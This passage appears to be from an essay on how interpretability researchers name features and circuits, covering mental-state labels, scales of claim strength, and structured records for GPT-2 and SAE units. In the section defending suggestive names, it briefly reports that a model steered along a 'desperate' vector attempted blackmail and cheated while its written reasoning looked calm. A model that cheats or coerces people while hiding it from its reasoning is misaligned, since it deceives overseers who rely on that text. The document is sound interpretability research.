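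Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* infers from the emotion experiments that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. Monitoring the "desperate" vector might well be useful, but "psychiatric" suggests a patient with a lasting condition, and the vectors showed no lasting state. The researchers encouraged this reading to some extent by writing about giving models a healthier "psychology".

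Critics also doubt that the features in well-known demonstrations are typical. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found many features whose automatic labels did not match how they behaved when active or when used for steering. It credits Anthropic's later work on steering with more cautious language about labels.

### The case for suggestive names

Feature 1,016,802 is labeled "Fictional content and entities", and its number suggests a dictionary of more than a million features. Without words, nobody could search that dictionary for signs of evaluation awareness, or remember what the numbers meant for long enough to discuss them. *Beyond the Black Box* keeps its labels for this practical reason. It uses them to help readers interpret its results, and treats descriptions from Neuronpedia as a cross-check, not as the truth.

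Suggestive words also help researchers decide what to test. If the 171 vectors had only been numbered, a researcher would have had no reason to try E44 on blackmail before the others. Anthropic argues that people who refuse to use psychological vocabulary will miss important behaviour. When its researchers describe the model as acting "desperate", they mean a measurable pattern of activity with demonstrated effects. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have seen nothing wrong.

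This defence is compatible with McDermott's test. He called a name like UNDERSTAND question-begging "until proven innocent", which allows a researcher to justify the name with evidence. The steering results justify the connection between "desperate" and extreme measures under pressure, but not the implication of feeling. The defence is also stronger for words in general than for mental-state words, because "text about deception" implies less than "deception" and is just as easy to search for and remember.

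### Whether labels sway judges

Critics and defenders of mental-state labels both assume that a label changes how people judge a feature. Direct evidence for this is hard to find, although the experiment would be simple. Researchers could show two groups of people the same texts and steering results, label the feature "deception" for one group and give the other only its number, then ask both what the feature does. A third group could see a plausible but wrong label. The same design would work with language models as judges.

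Researchers who study labels usually ask a different question. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. They also classified each feature as "Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break", and agreed on 70.0% of them. Cohen's κ was 0.576, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This makes the ratings more credible, but both researchers saw the same proposed interpretations, and the wording could have swayed them in the same direction and raised their agreement.

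The experiments on program names suggest that labels would also sway judgments about features. Misleading names led both people and some small language models to wrong answers, even though they could have checked the names against the complete function. Most readers of a system card can't run the model or inspect the feature, so they are less likely to notice a wrong label.

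## Proposals for stating what a label claims

When researchers call a head a "name mover", they may mean that the model needs it to produce the right name, that it copies names, or that its job in the network is to find the right name. These three claims share a label but need different evidence. In 2026 several groups proposed ways for researchers to state which claim they are making and how they tested it. The proposals conflict over what ordinary words such as "represents" and "necessary" imply, so choosing a more careful word isn't enough. A record with separate fields for a unit's inputs, effects and evidence is less ambiguous, and it lets researchers apply a limited version of Simonyi's check between neighbouring names.

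### Wording that goes further than the method

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They used a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs. Applied to a model that refuses harmful requests, the rungs are:

- Association: the activations predict whether the model will refuse.
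- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse.

Each claim got one rung for its method and another for its wording. Probing counts as association and ablation as intervention. "Correlates with" is on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the third. The score was

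gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method),

so a researcher who trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept has a gap of 3 − 1 = 2.

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

Therefore, 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supported. (The table omits one purely conceptual claim.) The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. It averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

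These figures measure how a reader could interpret a sentence, so a finding may be correct even if its sentence was counted. "May encode", for instance, counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers excused 12 claims whose gap depended only on conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main annotator, with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus, then classified the same claims from fixed instructions and produced rates from 34.4% to 65.6%. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the exact figure depends heavily on the annotator.

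The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its instructions for annotators put the word on the counterfactual rung, while its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A probing paper that used the word would have a gap of two rungs under the instructions and none under the checklist.

### Assumptions behind causal words

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state the assumptions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. They describe a case in which researchers intervened on the direction that seemed to represent a feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Activating an orthogonal direction had the same effect, so the first result did not show that the model relied on the first direction.

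According to Lin and Liu, experiments that patch activations from one prompt into another rest on at least three assumptions. The chosen parts must include all the relevant pathways, the patch must not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the score must measure the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and to number its assumptions in the main text. For each assumption, they want a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it.

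Lin and Liu found no section devoted to assumptions in the ten papers they examined, though six discussed some assumptions. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have found one in the main text. The smaller audit is better evidence, although one person coded its papers and Lin and Liu picked them by hand. They acknowledge that a required assumptions section could become boilerplate.

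### Six levels of claim about a feature

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about features by what the evidence has to show.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value from the activations better than a guess that ignores them |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The method recovers the feature's direction |
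| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when reconstructed activations replace the real ones |
| Causal deployment | Ablating or steering the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that researchers did not use to build it |

The kind of decoder can make a large difference. Suppose a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that takes a positive h to mean f₁ and a negative h to mean f₂ makes a mistake only when both are active. It explains

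1 − p/(1 − p)

of the variance, or about 95% when p = 0.05. A poor score for a linear probe would therefore be weak evidence that the features are missing.

A researcher does not have to establish the levels in order. A decoder can recover a feature's value even when nobody can determine its direction, and a substitute can preserve the model's behaviour while computing it differently.

The name of the lowest level conflicts with the pilot study. Saying that a layer "represents" a concept is the weakest claim on this scale, but Joshi and colleagues would put that wording on their highest rung.

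### Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity, a website whose main pages name no author, separates the kind of claim from the strength of the evidence. Its taxonomy, last updated in May 2026, gives every claim one of seven tags that extend Marr's levels: computational, algorithmic, representational, implementational, architectural, structural or transportable. "Structural" is for what the weights show before the model receives any input, and "transportable" is for features that carry over to another model.

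Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* gives the evidence for a claim one of five grades, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". The weakest kind of evidence limits the grade, so many ablations cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. The full verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim.

Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* uses head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, to show why the tag matters.

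| What "name mover" could mean | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Implementational: the head's activations affect answers on the name task | Ablation, plus weights that fit the claim |
| Algorithmic: the head carries out the copying step of a procedure | Swapping part of its activation between prompts changes the answer as the procedure predicts |
| Computational: the head's function is to identify and copy indirect objects | Behaviour across different kinds of prompt |

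A researcher who has only ablated the head can make at most the first claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* calls presenting an ablation result as an algorithm "level inflation" and describes this as the most common misuse of interpretability evidence.

The site's *Case Study* of copy suppression praises that name as a model for the field because it describes a measurable effect and would be wrong if the head did not suppress copying. "Name mover" is just as easy to refute, since it would be wrong if the head did not move names. The page on Mechanistic Validity's approach to constructs sets a stricter standard, under which a name needs a rule with measurable conditions, and researchers choose the metric, threshold and dataset before collecting evidence. "Copy suppression" doesn't specify a threshold. On web text, head 10.7 clearly suppressed the token it attended to in 78% of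 cases, and the name doesn't determine whether that is enough. Its advantage over "negative name mover" is that it describes an operation researchers can test on any text.

Mechanistic Validity's grades are not fully settled. *Case Studies* rates copy suppression as "causally suggestive", while *Verdicts* rates it one grade higher, as "mechanistically supported". *Case Studies* also says nobody has tested the claim outside GPT-2 small, although McDougall and colleagues had found weaker examples of copy suppression in Llama 2.

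The proposals also disagree about what "necessary" means. On the website, a unit is necessary if ablating it harms the behaviour more than ablating random parts of the same size does. Joshi and colleagues think this wording claims too much for an ablation, because they take necessity to be a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. Researchers can avoid the dispute by reporting what they ablated and how much the score fell.

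### Two names as records

The records below expand two names, "copy suppression head" and "comparative adjectives and adverbs". The second is an automatically generated label for an SAE feature in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

| Field | Head | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Address | GPT-2 small, layer 10, head 7, counting from zero | Gemma-2 2B, layer 12, ReLU SAE trained on 500 million tokens, feature 1507 |
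| Input | Attends to earlier occurrences of the token the model is about to predict | Active on comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" |
| Output | Lowers the logits of that token and closely related words | Unknown |
| Mechanism | Query comes largely from the predicted token; output weights make most tokens suppress themselves | Unknown |
| Inputs tested | Web text, 15 templates with names, repeated random tokens | Excerpts used for automatic labelling |
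| Evidence | Weights and ablation; copy suppression explains 76.9% of the direct effect on predictions, or 45% of the effect on loss when gains and losses both count | An automatic label, and a close match in an SAE trained on less data |

The record still doesn't fully identify the feature. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs in two sizes and at six sparsity settings, so it has to specify the size and the setting. The two unknowns are useful to anyone who wants to steer with the feature, because "comparative adjectives and adverbs" sounds like a description of what the feature would make the model write.

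The field for tested inputs matters because a label also depends on which examples researchers compare. Joshi and colleagues point out that if all the honest texts in a test are also formal, "honesty" and "formality" fit a feature equally well. For feature 1507, a good test would include comparatives without "than", as in "a faster train", and "than" without a comparative, as in "other than".

Different results would refute each field:

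- Address: someone loads the same model and SAE and finds a different unit at that index.
- Input: the head's attention stays the same when researchers change the model's prediction but not the text, or the feature is active on "other than" and inactive on "a faster train".
- Output: the attended token's logit usually doesn't fall when the head attends to it. For the feature, researchers first have to ablate or steer it to have a claim to refute.
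- Mechanism: the weights don't match the description, for example because they don't favour attending to the predicted token.
- Inputs tested: this is a log, so it is false only if researchers recorded it wrongly. But if the head behaved differently on computer code, they would have to narrow the other fields.
- Evidence: a repeat of the experiment gives a different number, or an unrelated unit does just as well.

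### Matching one record with the next

Simonyi's check works on functions because a name such as XwFromXl describes both the input and the output. A one-word label for a network unit usually describes only one of them. If the feature that responds to business and promotes "war" were labeled just "business", it would seem not to fit a later unit that responds to war. With separate fields for input and output, a researcher can compare the first unit's output with the second unit's input.

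In the sentence that ends "John gave a drink to", head 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to earlier occurrences of whatever the model is about to predict. Their records match because head 9.9 produces a prediction and head 10.7 uses one.

Suppose a researcher had taken the older name "anti-induction" to mean that head 10.7 searches for the current token, as induction heads do. The current token is "to", so the head would not use a prediction of "Mary", and the records would not match. The attention pattern would show which record was wrong. A head that searched for "to" should attend to "the", which followed the earlier "to", but head 10.7 attends to "Mary".

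Addresses can also reveal mistakes. An easy one is to write that the three name movers supply head 10.7 with its prediction. Only heads 9.6 and 9.9 can do this, because the third, head 10.0, is in the same layer as head 10.7, and heads in a layer run in parallel.

Two units with the same label may not be directly connected. If one unit adds direction d to the residual stream h and a later unit responds to the weighted sum e·h, the strength of their direct connection is e·d. With d = (0.8, 0.6), a later unit with e = (0.6, 0.8) has a connection of 0.96, while one with e = (0.6, −0.8) has a connection of 0. Both later units might be active on text about Texas, and researchers might label all three units "Texas", but the unit with e = (0.6, −0.8) gets no direct input from the first unit. For attention heads, the calculation also involves the query and key matrices.

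Researchers can test the connection on real text by ablating heads 9.6 and 9.9. If these heads supply the prediction, head 10.7 should then attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues' explanation of the backup heads fits this expectation.

Mechanistic Validity recommends a related check, comparing a label with the unit's weights. One set of heads in GPT-2 small helps complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The heads' weights raise the logits of years after 32 and lower those of earlier years, as they should if the label is right.

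Records therefore allow part of Simonyi's check. A mismatch shows that a record is wrong or that the units are not connected as the researcher thought, but a match is only a reason to look at the weights. The check can't reveal a bug in the network, because the records don't affect what the network computes.

### What a catalogue would cost

A circuit diagram has room for labels of two or three words, but not for thirty records of six fields each. Most readers would probably see only the short name and follow a link to the record if something looked doubtful. People would still quote the short name by itself, so it would have to be reasonably accurate too.

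Testing takes more work. If one person needed an hour per feature, a million features would take 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Software can fill in rough descriptions of inputs and outputs, and language models can check whether a write-up is missing evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a prompt for this. In its example, an explanation of a toy circuit for the indirect-object task met most of the criteria but did not report results from several random starts. Such an audit evaluates the write-up without rerunning the experiments.

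Calling something "the smallest circuit" rather than "a circuit" also commits researchers to far more work. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out that a single working example proves that some circuit of at most k parts is sufficient, whereas proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient means ruling out every smaller one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 different sets of three. The work needed to settle a claim also grows with the inverse square of the result's distance from the pass mark, so halving the distance quadruples the work.

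A completed catalogue of one SAE's features may not apply to the next SAE. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on small amounts of data from Gemma-2 2B and compared their features with those of SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder weights both selected that pair and both had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

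| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU SAE | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full versions, so good reconstruction doesn't indicate that the features will be the same. Labels could also change. The features in one loosely matched pair were labeled "medical topics" and "mathematical expressions, code snippets", while those in the closely matched pair that includes feature 1507 had nearly identical labels.

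Both features in that pair were number 1507, which suggests that the two SAEs began from the same random numbers. Comparing SAEs with different starts is probably a harder test. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different starts learned substantially different features. Another study they cite found that the unstable features carried little information useful for prediction and clustered in groups of directions that did recur. A catalogue might therefore last longer if it described some groups as a whole instead of naming each direction.

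Retraining the network itself causes the same problem. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a network based on the wiring of a fly's visual system, found that the circuits that passed its test varied between trained versions of the network. It recommends stating the trained version along with the model family, the intervention and the way of dividing up the circuit. A retrained GPT-2 small would still have a head 10.7, but that head might not suppress copies. Researchers could repeat the weight tests on all 144 heads to look for ones that do, so the tests in a record are more likely than the address to remain useful after retraining.
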